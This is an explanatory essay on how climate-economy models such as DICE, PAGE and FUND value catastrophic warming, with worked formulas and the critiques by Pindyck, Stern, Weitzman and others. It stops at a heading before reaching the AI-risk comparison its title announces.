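# Do climate-economy models ignore catastrophe? The critiques by Pindyck, Stern and others, and their bearing on models of AI risk

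## How climate-economy models turn warming into money

An integrated assessment model (IAM) joins a climate model to an economic model, so that an economist can trace the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) on human welfare. Economists use these models mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value in dollars of the harm that one more tonne of CO2 causes. Policymakers have relied mostly on three IAMs. William Nordhaus of Yale University built the first version of DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, around 1990. Chris Hope built PAGE, and Richard Tol and David Anthoff built FUND.

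Critics say that these models miss the outcomes that matter most. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argues that modelers made up the equations for economic damage, and that nobody can learn from the models about catastrophe, which he defines as a very large loss of human welfare, however much warming causes it. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, also holds that the damage equations omit many possible impacts, including catastrophic ones. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, concede part of this. They call damage "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics", but think anyone weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the harm from warming needs estimates of it.

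Someone who burns coal pays for the coal but not for the harm to everyone else. A tax equal to the social cost of carbon (SCC) would charge them for that harm. According to Pindyck, economists who expect moderate warming with small effects put the SCC at perhaps $10 a tonne, while those who see a reasonable chance of catastrophe go as high as $200. Which group is right therefore determines whether the tax should change how people use energy a little or a great deal.

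### From emissions to temperature

A modeller first projects economic output and the CO2 released per dollar of output, then multiplies them to get emissions. Oceans and plants quickly take up about half of what people emit, and the rest builds up in the atmosphere. The models treat this carbon cycle differently. Mastrandrea explains in *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy* that carbon in DICE-2007 moves between air, ocean and land at fixed rates, while PAGE has an extra term for natural emissions that grows as the planet warms.

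Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the atmosphere, converts concentration into temperature. Each doubling adds the same amount of warming, so the relation is logarithmic. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, gives it as

T = S × ln(G/280) / ln 2

where S is climate sensitivity, G is the concentration of greenhouse gases in parts per million of CO2 or its equivalent, and 280 is the level before the industrial revolution. At 560 parts per million T equals S. At 700 parts per million, with S at 3°C, T comes to about 4°C. This is the temperature at which the climate finally settles. Getting there takes centuries, though much of the rise comes in the first 50 to 100 years.

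Nobody knows S exactly, and feedbacks are the reason. Without them a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet by only about 1.2°C, according to Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*. But warming alters clouds, ice cover and other parts of the climate, and those changes on balance add warming of their own. Suppose that each degree of warming brings on a further f degrees, which bring on f² more, and so on. The total is 1 + f + f² + …, which for f below 1 equals 1/(1 − f). Hence

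λ = λ0 / (1 − f)

where λ0 is the warming without feedbacks and λ is climate sensitivity, the same quantity as Weitzman's S. With λ0 at 1.2°C and f at 0.6, λ is 1.2/0.4, or 3°C. Move f to 0.8 and λ is 1.2/0.2, or 6°C. Raising f by a third has doubled the warming.

The same formula shows why high values of climate sensitivity are so hard to rule out. Roe and Baker illustrate this with an average f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which they call typical of studies of climate models. An f of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of about 3.4°C. Lowering f by one standard deviation gives 2.5°C and raising it by the same amount gives 5.5°C, so the sensitivity rises about twice as far as it falls. A symmetrical spread of values for f therefore produces a lopsided spread for climate sensitivity, with a long upper tail. Roe and Baker expected better knowledge of the individual feedbacks to shrink that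 tail only slowly.

Climate scientists have narrowed the range somewhat since then. The *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, give a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Nordhaus fixed the figure at 3°C in DICE-2007, whereas Hope runs PAGE many times with values drawn at random, a method called Monte Carlo analysis.

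### From temperature to lost output

Barrage and Nordhaus write the output that remains after climate damage and climate policy as

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × Y

Here Y is what the world would produce from its capital, labour and technology with no warming and no climate policy, Ω is the share that warming destroys, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. If warming destroys 5% and abatement takes 2%, the world keeps 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, of Y. This damage lowers output in the year it occurs but does not directly slow productivity growth. Economists call it a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which would accumulate.

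The damage function supplies Ω. In DICE-2007 Nordhaus used

d = aT² / (1 + aT²), with a = 0.002838

where d is the share of output lost at T degrees of warming. Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, explain where the coefficient comes from. Nordhaus estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost 1.77% of world output, a net figure that credits people's enjoyment of warmer weather as a benefit and includes an averaged allowance for catastrophe. He also assumed that damage rises with the square of temperature. Those two choices fix a. The denominator keeps the loss from ever passing 100%, and it also explains why the formula gives slightly less than 1.77% at 2.5°C.

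| Warming | aT² | Share of output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 0.018 | 1.7% |
| 5°C | 0.071 | 6.6% |
| 19°C | 1.025 | about 50% |

For comparison, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) reported that the hottest scenario climate modellers now use reaches 3.3°C by 2100, down from 4.6°C in the previous set. At 3.3°C the DICE-2007 formula gives a loss of 3%. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, even the 6.6% loss at 5°C means reaching any given level of income only about three and a half years late.

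Ackerman and colleagues remark that 19°C of warming, where half of output disappears, is far beyond even the most catastrophic climate scenarios. The figure is so high because damage depends on the square of temperature. With the same coefficient a, half of output would be lost at about 7°C if the formula used the cube, and between 4 and 5°C if it used the fourth power. Ackerman and colleagues knew of no empirical support for the square, even at temperatures people have already experienced. Barrage and Nordhaus cite later reviews of damage studies in support of the square and keep it in DICE-2023 with a larger coefficient, but they warn about using it at high temperatures.

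PAGE and FUND contain more equations. In PAGE, Hope calculates economic, non-economic and abrupt damage separately for each region of the world, and draws the exponent at random from between 1 and 3. In FUND, Tol and Anthoff use separate equations for agriculture, health, energy use, storms and several other sectors. The first 1 to 1.5°C of warming above the 1990 level is a net benefit in their model, because fewer people die of cold and households spend less on heating. The extra detail is not always based on extra evidence. Mastrandrea notes that Nordhaus scaled American estimates up or down for the rest of the world, and that FUND's energy estimates, which account for most of its economic damage, are British figures scaled in the same way.

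### The cost of cutting emissions

Abatement also takes a share of output. In DICE-2023 that share, for the year 2020, is

Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6

where μ is the fraction of emissions that the world eliminates. Eliminating all of them would have cost about 11% of output. Eliminating half would have cost about 1.8%, because the cheap cuts come first. By 2100 the cost of reaching zero falls to 2.7% of output, as clean technology gets cheaper and the economy emits less per dollar.

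Barrage and Nordhaus derive these costs from what they call "highly detailed process models". These are also IAMs, which causes much confusion. They represent the energy system piece by piece, and analysts mostly use them to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit already chosen. Mastrandrea calls this cost-effectiveness analysis. It requires no estimate of the damage the limit would prevent, so objections to damage functions don't apply to it. The dispute over catastrophe is about cost-benefit models such as DICE, PAGE and FUND, which put a price on damage and compare it with the cost of abatement.

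### Utility, risk and the discount rate

A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Most modellers capture this with the utility function

U = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where C is consumption per person and η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. (When η is 1, the logarithm of C takes the place of this formula.) If a later generation consumes twice as much as the present one, an extra dollar is worth half as much to it when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

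The curvature of this function also sets risk aversion, the willingness to give up more than the average loss to remove a risk. A person who consumes 100 and faces a 1% chance of losing 90 has an average loss of 0.9. To remove the risk, this person would give up about 2.3 for certain if η is 1, and about 8.3, more than nine times the average loss, if η is 2. So a modeller who subtracts only the average loss can give a rare disaster far less weight than the utility function implies. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that risk aversion and the trade-off between generations are distinct concepts, although economists often use one parameter for both.

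To compare losses in different years, economists convert them to present values. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives a simple case: at a discount rate of 3%, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. In the simplest version of the theory, which economists name after Frank Ramsey, the discount rate is

R = δ + ηg

The rate of time preference, δ, discounts future welfare simply because it is in the future. The term ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, discounts future dollars because the people who receive them will be richer.

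Stern and Nordhaus used very different values in this formula. Stern's figures below come from *A Critique of the Stern Report* (Regulation, 2006) and Pindyck. Nordhaus's come from Pindyck's account of the 2008 version of his work, except for the growth rate, which is calculated from the other figures.

| | δ | η | g | R | Value today of $100 lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $25 |
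| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about $0.47 |

The same loss counts for more than fifty times as much in Stern's calculation. Much of the gap comes from time preference. Replacing Stern's δ alone with Nordhaus's lowers the $25 to about $6. The gap matters greatly for catastrophe because the most severe warming, if it comes, is likely to come a century or more from now.

Stern defends a δ near zero on ethical grounds, because he holds that the welfare of people born later should count as much as that of people alive today. Nordhaus sets his parameters to match market interest rates and returns on capital. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he objected that Stern's case for immediate, sharp emissions cuts depended decisively on the near-zero rate. In a thought experiment quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, he supposed that scientists discover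 a wrinkle in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption now to remove it, which Nordhaus thought absurd. The justified payment is so large because Stern's discount rate exceeds the growth rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so a loss that grows with the economy shrinks little in present value, even if it starts in 2200.

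Pindyck sides with neither man and treats δ as a choice for policymakers. He writes that financial data suggest a δ of 2 to 5%, but he asks why investors' impatience should govern choices between generations, and he doubts that economists have any special authority on the ethics. He may well be right to leave the choice to policymakers, but a model then cannot produce a single SCC until somebody has chosen a value for δ.

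### Computing the social cost of carbon

To find the SCC, a modeller runs the IAM twice. The first run uses expected emissions, and the second adds one tonne of CO2 in a chosen year. The extra tonne slightly raises the CO2 concentration in the air, then the temperature, and then the damage, for a very long time. The modeller calculates the difference in consumption between the two runs for each later year, discounts each difference to the present, and adds them up.

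Nordhaus can also use DICE to find the emissions path that gives the highest total welfare. Along that path, the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions equals the SCC, so a carbon tax equal to the SCC would in principle produce that path. Using DICE-2007, he calculated a tax that starts at $7.40 per tonne of CO2 and rises to $25 in 2050 and $55 in 2100.

In 2010 the United States government's Interagency Working Group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with a range of inputs to get a figure for policy decisions. Using a central discount rate of 3%, at which $100 in a century is worth about $5.20 today, it got an average SCC of $21 a tonne. Three years later it used newer versions of the same models and got $33. Nordhaus's 2008 work implied about $20 or less, and Stern's review more than $200. Pindyck attributes the difference to their inputs for the discount rate, the cost of abatement, the response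 of temperature and the damage function. Swapping those inputs would have given Stern a low SCC and Nordhaus a much higher one.

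## 1990 to 2008: How DICE counted catastrophe as an average cost

Catastrophe makes up about two-thirds of the net damage at 2.5°C of warming in both DICE-99 and DICE-2007. In these versions, Nordhaus converted a small chance of a very large loss into a modest loss that occurs with certainty. Critics often say that DICE ignores catastrophe, which is roughly true of the first version but not of these two.

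### The first damage estimates

Nordhaus's first estimate, published in 1991, put the damage from a doubling of CO2 at 0.25% of American national income, or about $6 billion. *Assessing Climate Change Risks* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1993) traced the number to a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of it, $5.29 billion, was the value of land lost to the sea plus the cost of protecting coasts. The agency's economists had left out water supply, ecosystems and human health, and had assumed that storms, droughts and heat waves would not become more frequent.

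Fisher and Hanemann called this view of the risks "relatively sanguine" and noted that other researchers saw a higher chance of drastic or even catastrophic effects. They suspected economists were counting the effects they already had models for. They also thought the crucial issue might be the habit of stopping the analysis at a doubling of CO2, since concentrations could rise further.

Nordhaus accepted that the estimate was incomplete. *Climate Change Policy: Quantifying Uncertainties for Damages and Optimal Carbon Taxes* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) describes how he adjusted it for DICE. He raised the loss from 0.25% to 1% to cover what the estimate omitted, especially harm to things that nobody buys or sells, and then to 1.33% because poorer countries are more exposed than the United States. The final figure was the loss of world output at 3°C, and it rose to 5.3% at 6°C because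 damage increased with the square of temperature. Nordhaus did not calculate an allowance for catastrophe separately, though part of the increase to 1% could be read as one.

### The 1994 survey

To get better numbers, Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts from economics, other social sciences, the natural sciences and technology. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, reported an enormous range of answers and an equally large gap between mainstream economists and natural scientists. (The Institute for Policy Integrity later surveyed economists who had published on climate change in highly ranked journals.)

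Nordhaus asked experts about three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090 (A), 6°C by 2175 (B) and 6°C by 2090 (C). For each, they gave the probability of a "high-consequence" outcome, which he defined as the loss of 25% of global income indefinitely. Output fell by about the same percentage in the Great Depression. *Warming the World* (Nordhaus and Boyer, 2000) reports a mean probability of 0.6% for scenario A and 3.4% for scenario B, with medians of 0.5% and 2%.

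The experts also estimated the total loss of world output, with a best guess and a low and a high figure. Eighteen of them completed this part. Roughgarden and Schneider give the averages by discipline:

| | Best guess, 3°C by 2090 | Best guess, 6°C by 2090 | High estimate (90th percentile), 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% | 65.0% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% | 31.8% |
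| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% | 21.7% |

The natural scientists expected roughly nine times as much damage as the mainstream economists. But their averages exactly match the averages of just two respondents' answers, which put the loss at 6°C at 62% and 15%. So the survey is weak evidence of what natural scientists in general believed.

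The reported probabilities of catastrophe look low given these damage estimates. Two respondents gave high estimates of 30% or more for 3°C, which means that each saw at least a one in ten chance of losing a quarter of output. Even if the other sixteen saw no chance, the average would be at least 1.1%, nearly double the reported 0.6%. The same arithmetic gives an average of at least 6.7% for scenario C. The two respondents at 3°C may have expected the loss to be temporary, or Nordhaus may have excluded extreme answers. According to Roughgarden and Schneider, he dropped the three highest and three lowest estimates in another use of the survey.

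### From probabilities to a damage function

Nordhaus and Boyer used the survey to put a cost on catastrophe in DICE-99 and RICE-99, its regional counterpart. They first made the answers more pessimistic, because climate research since the survey had raised concern about abrupt change. In one simulation they cite, the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards shut down for at least 1,000 years after 4°C of warming in one century, but weakened and then recovered when the same warming took two centuries.

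They therefore doubled the probabilities, to 1.2% for 3°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C, and then applied the 1.2% to only 2.5°C of warming. They also raised the loss from 25% to 30% of world income and varied it by region. The United States, China and Japan would lose 22%, and western Europe and India, which they judged the most vulnerable, would lose 44%. The modellers say in the book that these adjustments were their own judgement.

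The last step was to turn each risk into a cost. Ackerman and colleagues describe the catastrophe term in DICE as an expected value, meaning the probability times the loss. In their 2000 book, however, Nordhaus and Boyer used a larger figure: the amount each region would be willing to pay to eliminate the risk, assuming a risk aversion of 4.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a society has a 5% chance of losing half its consumption. The average loss is 2.5%. To find what it would pay to remove the risk, take the utility function from the previous section, set normal consumption at 1, and look for the certain level of consumption c that is as good as the gamble:

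c^(1−η) = 0.95 × 1^(1−η) + 0.05 × 0.5^(1−η)

When η is 2, this becomes 1/c = 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05, so c is 0.952 and the society would pay about 4.8%. When η is 4, it becomes 1/c³ = 0.95 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35, so c is 0.905 and the society would pay about 9.5%, nearly four times the average loss.

The figures in the book show the same effect. For the United States, a 1.2% chance of losing 22% is an average loss of about 0.27%, but Nordhaus and Boyer enter 0.45%. For western Europe, the average loss is 0.53% and they enter 1.9%. For the world, a 1.2% chance of losing 30% is an average loss of 0.36%, and the cost in their summary is 1.02% of output. At 6°C, the average loss is about 2% and the cost is 6.94%. A risk aversion of 4 was also more cautious than the model's own treatment of welfare, which used an η of 1 in the original DICE and 2 in Nordhaus's 2008 work. So it is hard to accuse Nordhaus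 of neglecting risk aversion here.

Catastrophe was by far the largest item in the world's damage at 2.5°C:

| Item | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1.02% |
| Coasts | 0.32% |
| Settlements and ecosystems | 0.17% |
| Agriculture | 0.13% |
| Health | 0.10% |
| Other vulnerable industries | 0.05% |
| Enjoyment of leisure time in warmer weather | −0.29% |
| Total | 1.50% |

Catastrophe makes up 68% of the net total, or 57% of the damage before subtracting the benefit of warmer weather. Nordhaus and Boyer used these regional costs to set the damage functions in RICE-99. They then chose the coefficients of the quadratic damage function in DICE-99 so that the model would give nearly the same optimal carbon taxes and emissions cuts as RICE-99. The cost of catastrophe was then part of the coefficients of a smooth curve and no longer appeared as a separate quantity in DICE.

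The charge remained in DICE-2007. According to Ackerman and colleagues, Nordhaus put it at 1.2% of world output at 2.5°C and 4.7% at 6°C. The first figure is again about two-thirds of the 1.77% total. Nordhaus more likely kept his earlier method, so that both figures include a premium for risk, although Ackerman and colleagues call them expected values. If a catastrophe still meant losing 30% of income, an expected loss of 1.2% would require a 4% chance of one at 2.5°C, more than three times the probability in the 2000 book. In a later review of damage studies, Nordhaus added 25% to the damage he could quantify to account for several omitted kinds.

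### What a single number leaves out

Omitting a catastrophe is a different mistake from averaging it in, if averaging is a mistake at all. A modeller who averages in the 5% chance of losing half of consumption counts it as a certain loss of 2.5%, or 9.5% with a risk aversion of 4, so the recommended carbon tax rises with the probability. If the modeller omits the catastrophe, its probability has no effect on the tax. Averaging may be good enough for someone who wants one carbon tax and trusts the inputs.

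But DICE is deterministic: it follows one path for temperature and one for the economy. A run of DICE-99 deducts about 1% of output for catastrophe at 2.5°C, and the economy keeps growing. No run contains a world that has lost 30% of its income. A policymaker cannot tell from a run how likely that loss is, or how much of the deduction comes from the experts' answers, how much from doubling them and how much from setting risk aversion at 4. Raising η in the utility function does not change the deduction, which is fixed inside the damage function.

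DICE's single temperature path also leaves out the chance of much greater warming. With a 90% chance of 2.5°C and a 10% chance of 6°C, the charge should be 0.9 × 1.02% + 0.1 × 6.94%, or 1.61% of output, on Nordhaus and Boyer's own figures. The charge in a deterministic run at 2.5°C is 1.02%. In a world that has lost half its consumption, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when η is 2, so the benefits of emissions cuts there should get four times the weight. DICE weights them as if they went to people on its one prosperous path.

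Assuming a single size for every catastrophe matters even more. Nordhaus asked about a loss of 25%, and his method does not distinguish that from a loss of 90%. Yet with a risk aversion of 4, a society would give up 1.8% of its consumption to remove a 3% chance of losing 30%, and 55% to remove a 1% chance of losing 90%, even though the average loss is 0.9% in both cases. A modeller who represents every catastrophe by a 30% loss therefore excludes the outcomes for which risk aversion matters most.

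### Putting the spread of opinion back

Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist, and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, tested how much the choice of a single number affected the carbon tax. They fitted a probability curve to each set of low, middle and high estimates from the 18 experts and gave every expert equal weight. In 27 of the 36 sets, the expert thought damage was more likely to exceed the best guess by a wide margin than to fall equally far below it. The pooled answers implied a better than 10% chance of losing over a tenth of world output at 3°C. At 6°C by 2090, they implied a 50% chance of losing less than 6% of output and a 4% chance of losing half.

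Roughgarden and Schneider then drew a loss for 3°C and another for 6°C at random from the pooled answers, put a damage curve through them, and ran DICE to find the best carbon tax. They did this 1,000 times. The table gives the results in 1990 dollars per ton of carbon. (Dividing by 3.67 gives the price per ton of CO2.)

| Year | Original DICE | Median run | Mean of all runs | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
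| 1995 | $5.24 | $22.85 | $40.42 | $193.29 |
| 2055 | $15.04 | $51.72 | $84.10 | $383.39 |
| 2105 | $21.73 | $66.98 | $109.73 | $517.09 |

The most common result was a tax near zero, and Roughgarden and Schneider accept that the original DICE represents the most frequent opinion fairly well. But a quarter of the runs gave a 1995 tax of at least $50, and these pulled the mean up to almost eight times the DICE figure. About a third of the difference arose because the experts on average expected more damage than Nordhaus had assumed. The other two-thirds arose because the model is non-linear, so severe draws raise the tax by more than mild draws lower it.

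The exact amounts deserve little trust, and Roughgarden and Schneider themselves warned against taking them literally. They treated 18 opinions as one probability distribution, and the few pessimists supply most of its upper tail. Each run also assumes that the policymaker knows the true damage function from the start, so the mean of the 1,000 taxes isn't necessarily the best tax for someone who doesn't know it. However, they kept the 1992 DICE formula, which understates extreme damage. It divides output by 1 plus the damage, so a draw of total destruction removes only half of output.

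They also found that the discount rate could matter more than pessimism about damage. Halving the rate of time preference, from 3% to 1.5%, raised the best rate of emissions cuts by more than replacing the experts' middle estimates with their high ones did.

Schneider later built a model with Starley Thompson in which the North Atlantic circulation can collapse. Decanio (2000) summarises their result as showing that modellers who ignore abrupt changes probably overestimate people's capacity to adapt and recommend too little abatement. In the version of Hope's PAGE model that Stern's 2006 review used, the catastrophe occurs at random in only some runs.

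In 2008, Nordhaus ran DICE 100 times with random values for eight uncertain parameters, assuming that each followed a normal distribution around his best estimate. The runs with more warming had higher incomes, because faster growth produced more emissions and the damage function was too weak to cancel the gain. Ackerman and colleagues point out that so few runs with such distributions can reveal little about extreme events. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in any of the 100 runs.

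Nordhaus reported that DICE did not seem to respond in an extreme way to uncertainty about its main inputs. He concluded that DICE and models like it are of "limited utility" to anyone studying possible catastrophes, and he did not take the result as proof that catastrophe was unlikely.

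## 2006 to 2012: The Stern Review, Weitzman and tests of extreme outcomes

Stern's 2006 review put the cost of unchecked climate change at 5 to 20% of world consumption, now and forever, which was far higher than most earlier estimates. Stern differed from Nordhaus mainly in using a much lower discount rate and in drawing the damage from severe warming at random instead of using a best guess. Economists disagreed about which of these differences produced the higher estimate. Weitzman and the economist Frank Ackerman tested how the standard results change when a modeller makes extreme warming more likely or more harmful.

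### How the Stern Review modelled risk

Stern's team used PAGE2002, the 2002 version of Hope's model. The team ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing random values for 31 inputs (Dietz, Hope and Patmore, *Some Economics of ‘Dangerous’ Climate Change*, 2007).

One of those inputs was the exponent in the damage function. PAGE2002 calculates the damage from gradual warming as

d = β × (T/2.5)^γ

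where β is the loss at 2.5°C and γ is the exponent. The draws for γ ranged from 1 to 3, with 1.3 the most likely value and an average of about 1.8. If γ is 1, then 5°C of warming does twice as much damage as 2.5°C. If γ is 3, it does eight times as much.

Hope added a separate term for catastrophes such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet or the shutdown of the Atlantic currents:

d = L × p × (T − T*)

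The term applies only when warming T exceeds a threshold T*, which lies between 2 and 8°C and is most likely 5°C. Each degree above the threshold raises the chance of catastrophe by p, which ranges from 1 to 20 percentage points and is most likely 10. If the catastrophe happens, the loss L is between 5 and 20% of GDP, and most likely 10%.

In a run with the most likely values and 7.4°C of warming, the chance of a catastrophe is 24%, and the model deducts 24% of 10%, or 2.4% of output. With the worst values of all three inputs, the deduction at 6°C is 16%. The threshold, the chance and the size of the loss all vary between runs, but within each run Hope still multiplied the chance by the loss. His largest catastrophe was also smaller than the 30% loss that Nordhaus and Boyer had assumed. Dietz and colleagues call the equation "a genuine guesstimate", because the scientific literature gave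 some evidence about the threshold and almost none about the other two inputs.

The team ran two climate scenarios. In the baseline, the world warms by an average of 3.9°C by 2100 and 7.4°C by 2200. In the high scenario, thawing permafrost and wetlands release more methane and natural carbon sinks weaken, which adds 0.4°C by 2100 and 1.2°C by 2200. The team didn't say how likely the high scenario was relative to the baseline. In both, climate sensitivity could not exceed 4.5°C.

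Most of the damage comes late. In the baseline, the average loss is 2.6% of output in 2100 and 11.3% in 2200. In the high scenario, the loss in 2200 exceeds 35% in one run in twenty, and average warming by then is about 8.6°C. This 35% loss is often cited as the Review's worst case, and Stern later called it too small. It looks milder still because the Review assumes that, without climate change, consumption per person would rise from about $6,000 in 2001 to $79,000 in 2200. Even people who lost 35% of that would be several times richer than people were in 2001.

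To get a single figure, the team calculated the discounted utility of each run and averaged the results. They then asked what permanent percentage cut in consumption, starting today, would do the same harm. The answer was about 11% in the baseline and nearly 15% in the high scenario. Each run had its own discount rate, because the rate depends on growth and climate damage slows growth. The Review's social cost of carbon was $312 per tonne of carbon, or about $85 per tonne of CO2. (Pindyck's figure of more than $200 is much higher, and he may have been thinking of the price per tonne of carbon.)

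### Discounting or risk?

The team's treatment of the years after 2200 supports Nordhaus's objection to the near-zero rate of time preference. PAGE2002 stops in 2200, and the team assumed that the percentage loss in that year would continue forever. If population is constant, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1 give a fixed percentage loss in year t a weight of e^(−0.001t), so about 82% of the total weight falls after 2200. With a δ of 1.5%, only 5% does. Raising δ to 1.5% cuts the baseline estimate from 11.1% to 3.3%.

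Richard Tol and Gary Yohe also objected to the discount rate in their review of Stern's work, and they added that Stern had counted risk twice. Dietz and colleagues replied that the treatment of risk mattered about as much as discounting. They recalculated the cost in four ways, keeping Stern's discounting throughout:

| Method | Baseline | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value of every input | 3.5% | 4.6% |
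| Average value of every input | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Random draws, then the utility of average consumption | 10.4% | 12.7% |
| Random draws, then the average of utility | 11.1% | 14.7% |

In the baseline, the estimate rises by 7.6 percentage points from the first row to the last, almost exactly as much as it falls when δ goes up to 1.5%. More than half of the rise comes from replacing the most likely values with averages. Many of the inputs have lopsided distributions, so a modeller who uses the most likely value of each will underestimate the average loss. Risk aversion, which enters only in the last row, adds 0.7 points in the baseline and 2 points in the high scenario. So even if Tol and Yohe were right that Stern had counted risk twice, removing the premium for risk aversion would hardly change his result.

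The discount rate and the treatment of risk both raise the estimate, and their effects multiply. In the high scenario with a δ of 1.5%, the cost is 1.4% with the most likely values and 4.2% with the full treatment of risk. With Stern's lower δ, the corresponding figures are 4.6% and 14.7%. The full treatment of risk roughly triples the estimate at either rate, the lower rate more than triples it under either treatment, and together they raise it about tenfold. Nordhaus was right that Stern's figure needed a low rate, but a low rate with the most likely values would have produced a much smaller figure. Dietz and colleagues accept that a low rate is almost always necessary for severe damage in the far future to matter today.

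### When a few runs decide the result

Dietz and colleagues then fixed the damage exponent and varied η, with δ at 0.1%. These are the costs in the baseline scenario:

| Damage exponent | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 2.5 | 16.5% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% |

In the first three rows, a higher η lowers the cost because future generations are richer, so their losses count for less. In the last row, the cost falls slightly and then rises steeply as η rises, because some runs end in such poverty that aversion to risk outweighs the discounting of richer generations' losses.

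Very few runs account for the high overall cost. With an exponent of 3 and an η of 3, the cost is below 13.8% in 95% of runs, but the overall cost is 51.9%. The size of the catastrophe has a similar effect. When η is 3, raising the loss from 5% to 20% of GDP raises the total cost from 1.0% to 39.5%, again because of fewer than one run in twenty.

Results like these depend on details that are easy to overlook. The team capped losses at 99% of output, because a formula with a high exponent can otherwise give losses greater than world output. When η is 3, disutility rises with the inverse square of consumption, so in a run that reaches the cap, raising the cap from 99% to 99.9% would make the outcome 100 times worse. The number of runs may matter too. For the high scenario with η at 2, the paper gives a cost of 7.4% in one place and 9.2% in another, probably because the figures come from different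 sets of 1,000 draws.

Tol had found a related problem in the FUND model in 2003. In one of his runs, climate change made the economy shrink persistently, and the weight on future losses became infinite.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this is a general problem. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited experience, which includes few disasters or none. Their uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. But the value of an extra dollar rises very fast as people get poorer. Suppose that η is 2, so each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each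 halving then adds twice as much to the average as the previous one, and the total grows without limit. In Weitzman's model the probabilities eventually fall even more slowly than this, so the expected value of a dollar in the future is infinite, and so is the amount that people should give up today to secure one. Critics reply that the infinity disappears if utility has a lower bound, but Weitzman argues that the answer then depends on where the modeller puts the bound, which nobody knows how to choose.

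### Weitzman's damage function

A theorem about infinity does not tell a government how much to spend. In his work on greenhouse gas targets, which he circulated in 2010 and published in 2012, Weitzman turned to numerical examples. He thought the damage function in DICE was far too mild for high temperatures, though he noted that Nordhaus had never meant it for warming of more than a few degrees. He added one term to it, so that the share of consumption left after T degrees of warming is

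C = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Without the last term, this is the DICE function. Weitzman chose the two numbers in that term so that people would keep 50% of their consumption at 6°C and 1% at 12°C. The two functions give these losses:

| Warming | DICE, as Weitzman wrote it | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

(Weitzman used a slightly smaller DICE coefficient than 0.002838. With that value, the DICE losses would be 9% at 6°C and 29% at 12°C.)

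The new term makes almost no difference at low temperatures. At 3.3°C, which the hottest current scenario reaches by 2100, Weitzman's function gives a loss of 4% and the DICE function 2.5%. The two functions diverge above 4°C, where there are no observations to show which is better.

Weitzman admitted that he had no objective basis for his numbers. "All damage functions are made up", he wrote, especially for extreme situations. He did have evidence that such temperatures would transform the planet. For 6°C, he cited a survey of 52 experts about five possible tipping points, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the dieback of the Amazon. Their answers implied that about three of the five would occur. For 12°C, he cited a study of heat stress by Sherwood and Huber. They estimated that at 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live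 in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would probably kill. They calculated this survival limit for a naked, wet person resting in the shade in a gale, so in practice people would be in danger sooner.

He also noted that the planet was last about 10°C warmer some 50 million years ago, when alligators lived near the North Pole. Rapid warming of about 5°C also occurred in that period, but it took roughly 100,000 years.

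This evidence does not show that 6°C of warming would halve consumption rather than reduce it by 20% or 80%. The heat study is the strongest support for an enormous loss at 12°C, because it describes a direct physical limit on human life. The evidence for 6°C is weaker because it concerns changes in ice, forests and ocean currents, which Weitzman had no way to convert into lost consumption. Still, the DICE curve has no better support at these temperatures, and its estimate that 12°C would reduce output by about a quarter is hard to reconcile with the heat study.

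### How much the tail is worth

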